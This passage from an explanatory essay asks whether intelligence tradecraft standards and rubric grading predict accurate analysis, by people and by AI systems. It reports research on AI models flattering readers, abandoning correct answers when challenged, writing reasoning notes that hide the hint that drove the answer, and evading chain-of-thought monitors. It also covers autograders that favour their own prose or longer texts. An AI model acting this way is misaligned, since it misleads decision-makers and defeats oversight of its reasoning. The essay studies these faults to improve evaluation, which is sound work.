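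Weighing conflicting views resembles ICD 203's standard on alternatives, so this finding gives that standard some support. ICD 203 has no separate standard for comparing an event with similar past events, although this may be the more useful habit. In the experiment on the captured man and the four tribes, most British analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses ignored the tribes' population shares, and the Rating Scale has no obvious item under which a grader could have marked them down for it. The forecasting study shows what good forecasters' explanations tend to contain, but it does not show that adding a sentence about past coups makes a forecast of the next one better.

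### Persuading other people

Process accountability did have a clear benefit for readers. When raters changed their forecasts after reading a comment, they could credit the comment, and the researchers checked whether the new forecasts were more accurate. In one case, a forecaster explained that a no-fly zone over Syria was unlikely because it would require either the Syrian government's cooperation or the destruction of its air defences. A reader gave the comment 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 30 per cent to 15. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the reader's Brier score for that forecast improved from 0.18 to 0.045.

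Readers made a change in response to 10.6 per cent of comments from the process group, 9.9 per cent from the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent from the outcome group, so they were about 29 per cent more likely to act on a comment from the process group than on one from the outcome group. About 85 per cent of the changes improved accuracy in each group, and the average improvement was similar.

This matters because intelligence analysts write for other people. A reader who learns why the Torvan analyst expects an exercise can combine that reasoning with information the analyst lacks. However, the process group's comments were more persuasive without being better guides to accurate estimates. Readers benefited because revising their estimates usually made them more accurate, and some of that improvement may have had little to do with the comments. Most events forecast in such tournaments don't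 happen, so people who lower their estimates as the deadline approaches usually become more accurate.

The hybrid group nearly matched the best group on each measure. Its individual members were about as accurate as the outcome group's, and its comments were almost as persuasive as the process group's. An agency that wanted both accuracy and persuasiveness could add accuracy scores to its process grades.

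### When following good practice helps

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the value of process accountability depends on the task. Participants learned to predict a result from several clues. When each clue added to or subtracted from the answer separately, people who had to justify their method made better judgments than people held accountable for their results. That advantage disappeared on harder tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on another.

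The Torvan case is of the harder kind. Bridging vehicles at Kelm mean little alone, and so does a delivery of ammunition, since armies restock all the time, but together they would be alarming. An analyst who explains what each item suggests separately could satisfy a grader and still miss what they suggest together. De Langhe and colleagues think that justifying a method encourages people to work out a rule for each clue, which helps only when such rules fit the problem.

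Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2016) studied two opposite errors. A conformity error is sticking to standard practice when it no longer works, and a deviation error is abandoning it when it still works. Process accountability pushes people towards conformity errors, and outcome accountability pushes them towards deviation errors. Which kind of accountability is better therefore depends on how often standard practice fails.

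For most intelligence questions, the old assumptions usually hold. But the failures that lead to official inquiries often occur when those assumptions are wrong, as Israel's were about Egypt before October 1973. ICD 203 gives analysts some protection, since its third and fourth standards call for them to state their assumptions and weigh alternatives. Whether this is enough depends on whether analysts take the alternatives seriously or include them only to satisfy a grader.

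### Scoring real intelligence forecasts

The participants in these experiments were all volunteers working on public questions. Properly testing whether well-graded reasoning is more accurate requires accuracy scores for real intelligence. The Canadian unit that printed a score out of ten beside its probability terms showed that such scores can be produced, which many people had thought impossible. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what had happened.

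The analysts did very well, generally giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones. Their main fault as a group was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of this arithmetically, by moving the stated probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

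A grader would have struggled to find this underconfidence in any single report. An analyst who writes "70 per cent" and carefully explains the doubts looks prudent, and a grader can tell that the number should have been higher only by comparing many such forecasts with what happened.

The Canadian results don't show that analysts elsewhere are equally good, because some questions are much easier than others. But because the Canadians had written down numbers, they could work out a batting average for their estimates, which Abbot Smith complained nobody could do for the CIA's.

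Friedman and Zeckhauser (2016) argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that other agencies could do the same without changing how they write reports. For example, an analyst could record a percentage and a deadline in a private database when the report goes out, even if the reader sees only "unlikely".

In a chapter for the US National Research Council, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections to scoring accuracy. Several of them are about bad luck, such as an unforeseeable shock that makes a sound forecast look foolish. Averaging over many forecasts takes care of most of this. Others need more specific answers:

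- Deadlines are arbitrary. Suppose that in 1988 an analyst thought the Soviet Union would probably collapse within ten years but not within five. It collapsed in 1991, so the five-year judgment looks wrong. With numbers, the analyst still gets credit for coming close. Someone who said 30 per cent for five years and 60 per cent for ten would have Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.16 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A colleague who said 2 per cent for both would get 0.96 each time.
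- Some forecasts depend on a policy that the government never adopts. A reviewer can't score these, but can still score the rest.
- Officials may act on a warning and prevent the event. Analysts can reduce this problem by stating what they expect if the government does nothing, though the forecast can't be scored if the government then acts. This costs the agency some of its most important cases, so accuracy scores will always say less about successful warnings than about routine forecasts.
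- Analysts may exaggerate a threat on purpose because missing it would be much worse than a false alarm. If they do, the official cannot tell how likely the threat is. It is better for analysts to give their honest estimate and for officials to decide how much risk they will accept.

Tetlock and Mellers also take seriously the danger that people will cheat. Managers at the food company Heinz earned bonuses only when profits rose from one year to the next, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid some bills early to produce steady growth. Analysts could improve their accuracy scores by forecasting things that are almost certain. The best protection is to have someone else choose the questions, or to compare analysts only with others who answered the same ones. Analysts can also game process grades, and using both accuracy scores and process grades would make it harder to look good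 by gaming either.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Comparing the accuracy of two groups takes more forecasts than one might expect. Suppose each event in a set has a 70 per cent chance of happening. Analysts with good process scores say 70 per cent every time, and analysts with poor ones say 50. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens, which is better by 0.16, and 0.49 if it does not, which is worse by 0.24. The average advantage of the better forecast is

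0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04

The advantage on a single question is always either 0.16 or −0.24, so its standard deviation is 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.183/√*n*. For the expected advantage to be two standard errors from zero, the usual rough threshold for a convincing result,

*n* = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

Even with 84 questions, researchers would get a convincing result only about half the time, because the measured advantage is as likely to fall below 0.04 as above it. They would need about 165 questions for an 80 per cent chance of success. The gap in this example is also large. If the weaker analysts said 60 per cent instead of 50, the average advantage would shrink to 0.01, and researchers would need about 336 questions to put it two standard errors from zero.

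A single analyst is unlikely to produce that many scorable forecasts in a year, but an agency can. The Canadian unit's 1,514 would have been plenty, and if a tenth of the thousands of products Fingar mentioned contained a scorable forecast, ODNI would have had several hundred. The forecasts would have to cover a range of subjects, because twenty forecasts about the same war may all turn out right or wrong together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

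Researchers would also have to allow for noisy grades. Suppose the true correlation between the quality of reasoning and accuracy is 0.5. In the Melbourne experiment, the average score from three raters had a reliability of 0.61. If the accuracy measure had a reliability of 0.3, because each analyst had made only a few forecasts, the expected correlation between the two measures would be

0.5 × √(0.61 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

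A study would need about 170 analysts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small. A researcher who studied 40 would probably find no statistically significant correlation, and might wrongly conclude that the standards don't predict accuracy.

Other problems could distort the result even in a large sample. Agencies put the most care into reports on the hardest questions, so well-graded reports could be less accurate on average even if the care helped. Researchers would need to compare reports on the same question, or at least on questions of similar difficulty. Vague reports are also a problem, because nobody can score the accuracy of a judgment that the situation "bears watching". If researchers drop such reports, they will lose many of the badly graded ones and have less variation in grades to study.

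The remaining problem is hindsight. People who know that a forecast failed tend to think less of the reasoning behind it, so graders should not know the outcome. ODNI has an advantage over outside researchers because its graders scored many of the products in its database before anyone could know the outcomes. An analyst or contractor with the right clearances could extract the forecasts, look up what happened and calculate the correlation between grades and accuracy. This would cost little compared with training every new analyst in the standards.

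### Whether accuracy is the aim

Some scholars doubt that accuracy is the right test. Mark Lowenthal, John Gentry and Stephen Marrin have each argued that it is not the only aim of analysis. An overall accuracy score does not answer the questions in the title of Lowenthal's 2008 article, "Toward a Reasonable Standard for Analysis: How Right, How Often on What Issues?" For example, an agency that is right about elections 95 per cent of the time has still not done well if it is wrong about one invasion.

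Fingar likewise thinks that getting everything right often matters less than giving useful insights to the right people in time. In his example from Iraq, officials were paying local militias to protect an oil pipeline. They were pleased that nobody had attacked one section for more than six weeks, until an intelligence analyst pointed out that the section wasn't working, which was probably why insurgents had left it alone. The analyst's comment was useful, but it wasn't a forecast, so it would have earned no credit in an accuracy score.

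Disagreement about the aim also troubled an earlier attempt to grade analysis. In *Review of National Intelligence*, Marchio describes a small team that reviewed the US agencies' products in the mid-1970s. The team judged more than half of 99 items in one month's reports, apparently on East Asia, to be "marginal" or "filler", a criticism more of their usefulness than of their accuracy. Members of the agencies' governing board replied that reviews should reflect readers' opinions, not just those of other intelligence officers. The team's deputy chief wrote that its members were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors", and its published reviews ended after three issues.

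These critics are right that accuracy is not enough, but process grades still need to be tested, because they don't measure usefulness directly either. Only the fifth standard deals with relevance, and the grader has to guess what the reader needed. If the aim is to help officials see what they have missed, an agency could ask them what a report led them to consider or do differently, some weeks after they read it. It could then check whether well-graded reports did better.

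Accuracy also matters to most of the other aims. A warning is useful because the threat may be real, and an official who moves 300 trainers because of a clear, timely but mistaken report would have been better off without it. The main exception is reports that explain a situation without predicting anything, but even these contain claims that later evidence can confirm or refute, such as whether oil was flowing through a pipeline.

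## Applying the standards to analysis written by AI

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a report written "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. Neither phrase is a quotation from Ellis, who said in the same speech that the agency's planned AI "coworkers" won't "do the thinking for our analysts".

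So an AI system wrote a report, but it's unclear from the accounts whether a person chose the subject, picked the sources or approved the text. The report may not have been an analytic product, because agencies also call a raw report from a single informant an intelligence report. Most of the nine tradecraft standards hardly apply to raw reports.

Ellis expects AI to help draft key judgments on all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. His director, John Ratcliffe, promised "smart risks" with new technology in CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), but added that "only people can decide which path to follow".

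ICD 203 was written for human analysts and does not mention AI. A grader could still mark an AI system's paragraph on Torva with the same Rating Scale, but some marks would mean less than they do for a human analyst.

### Checking the sources

Language models sometimes invent sources, which human analysts rarely do, although they do misread them. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask researchers how anyone could verify that a model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. The staff note that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may fabricate sources entirely, but they do not offer an answer.

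A reviewer can begin to test traceability by checking that each source exists. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Of 200 links from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. Software can easily catch this failure by testing every link or matching every catalogue number against an agency's own database.

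The next check is whether the source supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They split each answer into single statements and checked each statement against the pages the answer cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of the statements had no support in the cited sources. The models in both studies are old and newer ones probably do better, but the method still works, and an agency could apply it to whichever model it uses.

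The number of endnotes a reviewer should check depends on how often endnotes are wrong. If 30 per cent are faulty, a random check of five will find at least one faulty endnote 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If 5 per cent are faulty, the same check will find one only 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), although a report with 20 endnotes will contain at least one 64 per cent of the time. Spot checks can therefore expose a bad model, but passing one is weak evidence that a good model's report has no faults. To clear such a report, the reviewer should check every source behind the key judgments, such as the clerk's report on ammunition at Kelm.

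Neither check detects what the model left out. The CIA's reviewers found that the 2017 assessment on Russia had omitted contrary evidence. An AI-written report could do the same, and its endnotes would still pass every test. To catch such omissions, a reviewer needs a list of the documents the system retrieved as well as those it cited.

### Probabilities from a model

A model can easily follow the form of ICD 203's rules on likelihood by choosing a term from the table, stating confidence in a separate sentence and explaining its uncertainty. Finding out whether the events it calls "likely" happen 55 to 80 per cent of the time requires comparing its judgements with outcomes.

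The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which models and people forecast the same kinds of events. In October 2025 it reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested by then. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, the extra 0.02 would mean that GPT-4.5's were typically off by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

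A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured calibration separately, using 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were settled after the models' training data ended. All five models were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, and nearly 40 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only one model did better than always forecasting the base rate.

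These results are compatible with ForecastBench's because the questions and scoring differ. They suggest that an agency shouldn't assume a model is well calibrated because it does well on other tests or reasons at length. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were underconfident, the opposite fault, so a manager used to moving human estimates closer to 0 or 100 percent could make a model's estimates worse.

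An AI analyst also has an advantage in calibration. A model can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, far more than a human analyst could in a year, and the agency can work out a correction to its probabilities once the outcomes are known. The questions must concern events after the model's training data ends, or the outcomes may already be in that data. The agency would also have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model or its standing instructions.

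### Facts, assumptions and alternatives

The most detailed attempt to apply the tradecraft standards to AI is Gerald McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). It examined the third standard, on separating intelligence from assumptions and judgments, and the fourth, on analyzing alternatives. McMahon, then a senior US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, chose these two because they looked easiest to test with a simple tool and a sample set of documents. He described what the tool would have to do but reported no results.

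His example is a surveillance team's report on a suspected spy, who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A tool that summarises this as driving "evasively" turns an observation into a judgment. To meet the third standard, it should first give the facts, quoting the team where possible. It may then suggest that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, but it should cite a source on what such behaviour looks like, so the analyst can decide whether that description fits this case. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should withdraw the suggestion.

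For the fourth standard, McMahon wanted each alternative to be plausible and to come with its own assumptions. The tool should also explain why the alternative is weaker than the main judgment. That last requirement matters most with current systems. A human who includes three alternatives has at least spent some time on each, but a model can produce a dozen hypotheses about Torva in seconds, so the length of its list is no evidence of effort. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal, warns that generative models create many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts may give too much weight to assessments that sound authoritative.

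A grader could change the evidence to test whether a model has weighed its alternatives or only listed them. If the clerk at Kelm now reported that ammunition had arrived, the probability of an attack should rise sharply and that of an exercise should fall. If the model rewrites the sentence about the clerk but leaves its estimates unchanged, it has only listed the alternatives. The grader should also try a change that shouldn't affect the estimates, such as the colour of the vehicles.

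Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) would give the model a format for this, but the trials described earlier tested ACH only on people, so they don't show whether it helps a model. It may not, because its scoring rule discards supporting evidence no matter who applies it, and a model could use Bayes' rule instead. The problem of the captured man and the four tribes would make a good test because it has a correct answer and a tempting mistake. Researchers would need to change the names and numbers in case the model had seen the published version.

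### The same question asked differently

Models tend to shape their answers to suit the reader, which ICD 203 forbids and researchers call sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, as a good analyst would, but in about 15 per cent of all cases a model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. An official who tells an AI system "I think Torva is bluffing" may therefore get an assessment that agrees and includes endnotes to support it.

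The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when nobody has expressed an opinion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini, a small model, did this on 13 per cent of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length first. Better models seem to make this error very rarely, but comparing the lengths of two rivers is much easier than judging a government's intentions.

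An agency can test for both problems by giving the AI the same file on Torva many times, changing only the wording of the question or a cover note stating the reader's opinion. If the AI estimates the chance of an attack at 10 per cent for a sceptical reader and 35 per cent for a worried one, the agency has found a fault that no grader could have seen in either report alone. The agency can't run this test properly on a human analyst, who would remember the first attempt.

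The seventh standard, on explaining changes in judgment, raises a new problem when an agency replaces its model. Suppose the agency does this in April. In March it reported almost no chance of a Torvan attack, and in May it puts the chance at 10 per cent. The new images may have caused the change, or the new model may give higher estimates from the same evidence. To find out, the agency could give the new model the March evidence. If the estimate is still 10 per cent, the change came from the model rather than from Torva, and the agency should say so in its report.

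### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The standards reward an analyst for setting out the evidence and logic that lead to a conclusion. There is good evidence that a language model's written reasoning is sometimes not what led to its answer, and a grader who has only the text can't tell when.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions, asked them to reason step by step, and added an irrelevant cue to the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the answer the cue pointed to, only one mentioned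 the cue. The others gave different reasons for the wrong answer.

Later models write long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people hoped that these notes would be more honest. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Claude's notes were about 40 per cent longer on average when they left out the hint, so a grader who takes length as a sign of care would tend to prefer the misleading ones.

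In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, another Anthropic team, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was valid arithmetic, but the model had not used that method.

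An intelligence report is even further removed from the model's actual reasoning than its working notes are, because the model writes the report for a reader after finishing the notes. Suppose the instructions to an AI system mention in passing that the director expects a Torvan attack. The report might forecast one, cite the satellite images and weigh an exercise as the alternative, earning high marks for sources, alternatives and logic. If the director's opinion decided the forecast, nothing in the text would show it. Reviewers of the 2017 assessment could interview its drafters about pressure from above, but a model questioned in the same way would only produce another explanation, which could also omit the director's influence.

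These experiments may make the problem look worse than it is. A model doesn't need written notes to follow a hint, so it can easily leave the hint out of them. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, made the task hard enough that the models had to work through it in writing. The notes then revealed much more of what the models were doing, and the models needed considerable help to hide it. By this reasoning, a grader can put more trust in a model's notes when it traces a shipment through forty documents than when it names a probability of war, which it could do without notes.

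### Human analysts rationalise too

People are also bad at reporting their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost pair, which 40 per cent chose, compared with 12 per cent for the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Heuer suspected something similar of intelligence analysts. The argument is that if process grades are worth having for people despite this problem, they are also worth having for models.

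An argument's quality also doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. A reader can check whether the vehicles are at Kelm, the earlier exercises took place and the clerk is reliable. If all three are true, an exercise is the best explanation, whether the author is an honest analyst, a flatterer or a machine.

This is right about the parts of a report that a reader can check, which most of the standards cover. It is weaker where the reader has to rely on the author. A reader can't derive 10 per cent rather than 25 from the Torvan paragraph, because the number depends on how the author weighed things that don't fit on the page. The reader also can't see which documents the author chose to leave out. Agencies have other reasons to trust human analysts, such as their track records, the colleagues who have argued with them and the careers they don't want to lose. For a model, agencies have to build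 equivalent grounds for trust through testing.

This is more urgent at scale because, if every desk uses the same model, they may all lean towards what the director wants to hear, and their agreement will look like corroboration. When only one analyst in a hundred leans that way, colleagues may notice and object.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed usually get lost when the finished report goes out, and that AI tools could preserve them in a searchable log. Such a log would help, but the model's own account of why it rejected a hypothesis would be less trustworthy than a record of the searches the software ran, the documents it opened and the instructions it received. That record lists events, whereas the model's account is more written reasoning, so the experiments on hints apply to it.

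### The rules on AI in analysis

McMahon worried that analysts would let a tool's output replace their own judgment. He proposed adding a passage to ICD 203 that would require anyone using generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain the reasoning, the evidence and their confidence. He also suggested that two committees imagine future intelligence failures caused by AI tools and work backwards to prevent them. ODNI has not added his passage to ICD 203.

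ODNI put some similar rules in a separate directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which it signed on 17 January 2025. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or the protection of sources prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must design their AI so that staff can comply with ICD 203 and ICD 206, and they must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. They must also audit their systems and test them for unexpected changes in performance. ICS 206-01 covers how analysts cite AI output.

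Most of ICD 505 does not apply to free public tools that an agency has not modified, if staff use them lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. The directive therefore largely does not cover an analyst who puts unclassified news reports into a free chatbot, though ICD 203 still applies to the resulting product. Making a person accountable works only if that person can find the faults, and an analyst who signs an AI draft after reading it once is in the same position as a grader who has only the text.

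The directive's future is uncertain. It took its minimum rules on risk from a 2024 presidential memorandum, which President Trump rescinded, along with "associated guidance", in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), dated 5 June. The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and keeps agency heads accountable for its lawful use, but contains nothing specific about analytic standards. It calls for a new government-wide policy within 90 days, by early September, after which the agencies must revise their own. It also gives the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was drafting its own policy framework and standards.

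US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) adds a duty that could matter more for analysis than any of these. It requires the head of each intelligence agency to "track and evaluate performance" of the agency's AI, including its efficacy and trustworthiness. The law doesn't define efficacy for a system that writes assessments, but an agency could reasonably take it to include whether the system's forecasts come true. The 2004 Act never required anyone to check whether human analysts' forecasts came true.

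## Grading and training AI advisers with rubrics

AI systems can write far more reports than ODNI's graders could read, so agencies will probably want AI to do some of the grading. An autograder is an AI model that scores a text against a rubric. Developers can set one up by simply pasting the rubric and a report into a prompt and asking for a score. They can also use the scores to train an AI adviser, a system that writes assessments or recommendations for a decision-maker. Training demands more of a rubric than grading does, because the adviser changes in whatever way raises its score.

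### One plain rubric and four cleverer methods

At RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a model to grade open-ended writing:

- Single rubric. The model gets the instructions, the scale and the text in one prompt and returns a score.
- Metaprompting. Another prompt first gets a model to rewrite the rubric with clearer rules, examples and a role for the grader to play.
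- List of items. The model checks one required item at a time and answers yes or no, and software adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition. A second model splits the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and software adjusts their weights to fit a set of invented, pre-scored examples.
- Prompt optimisation. A program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on such examples.

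They tried these methods on four sets of texts that experts had already scored: 235 argumentative essays by American schoolchildren, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. For each one, they measured the average distance between the model's score and the experts', adjusted for the length of the scale.

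The single rubric did best, cutting the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline autograders. This is a large improvement if the adjustment means dividing by the scale's range, because 20 points on the six-level essay scale would then be one whole level. But it is weak evidence for plain rubrics, because the baseline autograders also used single-rubric prompts. They differed in the models they used: two versions of Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, and a very small version of GPT-4.1. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from using a better model.

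The comparison among the five methods is the better evidence for simplicity. Splitting the criteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches. Rewriting the rubric and optimising the prompt also did badly, often because they added noise or fitted the invented examples too closely.

Dev and colleagues' result suggests that an agency should try ODNI's Rating Scale as it stands before paying anyone to break each of the nine tradecraft standards into ten smaller ones. It isn't a reason to merge the nine into one grade, because Dev and colleagues wanted a single accurate score, while an analyst needs to know whether the sourcing or the logic was at fault.

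None of the four tasks was policy analysis. The essays come closest, but a school essay has no secret sources and no probabilities that later events could test. The graders were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues found that their best autograder matched or beat people without expertise, but they compared it with just three administrative assistants on essays and three research assistants on biology. They advise developers to check any autograder against subject experts before using it. The 64 Melbourne reports that fifteen people scored would make a good test of autograders for intelligence analysis, because the average of so many raters is a fairly reliable standard.

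Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on a task closer to judging policy analysis, because no one can look up the answer. Experienced researchers scored proposals for research on AI safety. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers expressed strong confidence, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would average 50. With 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was only about two standard errors better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but the gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is a reason not to assume that a model that marks school essays well can also judge a case for or against moving troops.

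Baig and colleagues also had the researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and say this helped raise agreement. This mildly supports ODNI's practice of having two graders discuss a report.

### Length, order and the grader's own prose

Autograders can also have consistent preferences that have little to do with quality. Dev and colleagues list three from earlier research: autograders can favor their own output, longer texts, and options in a particular position. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that found the same three. In that study, GPT-4 still agreed with human preferences about as often as people agree with one another, so high average agreement doesn't rule out a bias.

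A model's preference for its own output matters most when the same model both drafts and grades reports. Suppose human graders, without knowing who wrote which, give an agency's human-written reports an average of 16 points out of 24 and its AI-written reports 15. The model that wrote the AI reports gives the human-written ones 15 and its own 18. Relative to the human graders' scores, the model's scores favour its own work by four points, and a manager who saw only the model's scores would think the AI was outperforming the analysts. Grading the same reports with another developer's model could help find the cause. If that model also gives 15 and 18, both models probably reward something common to AI prose, such as its length or tidy structure.

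An agency could test for a preference for length by padding a report with sentences that add nothing and seeing whether the score goes up. Human raters also favor length. In the forecasting tournament, they gave higher marks to the participants judged on their reasoning, partly because those participants wrote more.

Autograders can also be too harsh. Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI graders with human labels on samples from seven benchmarks, including one of essays by people learning English. On those essays, three inexpensive language models gave the same level as the human raters only 14 to 30 per cent of the time, while a human rater matched the average of the others 51 per cent of the time. The models tended to score lower than people on most of the graded scales. If a grader is always harsh by about the same amount, an agency can measure the difference on a sample and add it back.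 A preference for length is harder to correct because it raises some reports' scores more than others.

### Why three graders may count as fewer than two

Averaging the scores of several graders, as the Melbourne researchers did with people, can compensate for the unreliability of any one grader. This works well if the graders' errors are independent, but AI models often share training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes.

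Suppose each grader's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of *c*. The variance of the average of *k* graders' errors is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*² = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

Adding graders shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The table shows the error variance of the average score as a share of a single grader's.

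| Graders averaged | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.21 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three graders' scores removes a third of the error variance, and averaging more scores can remove at most half.

The middle column comes from a measurement in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim gave AI graders pairs of answers in which the better answer was already known, and recorded which pairs each grader got wrong. Their main group had ten graders: five small open models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between the graders' errors was 0.21, so by the formula the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent graders.

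Better models were more alike in their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. On a harder set, where they averaged 71 per cent, a majority vote lowered accuracy to 68 per cent.

Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but that more accurate models do too. Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors even between ordinary language models and Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities without an explanation. When Jev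 was confidently wrong, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. The mixed group provided more independent information, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models on the 400 pairs because the small models were often wrong.

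Adding a human grader may help more than adding another model, since people probably make different mistakes from models. If a person and a model were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, averaging their scores would leave 55% of the error variance of a single grader. Averaging three leading models with an error correlation of 0.56 would leave 71%. None of these studies measured the correlation for tradecraft scores, but an agency could do so using a few dozen reports with trustworthy scores.

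### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers train models on rubric scores by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Someone, often another model, writes a rubric for each question and gives each criterion a weight. Faults get negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the same question.
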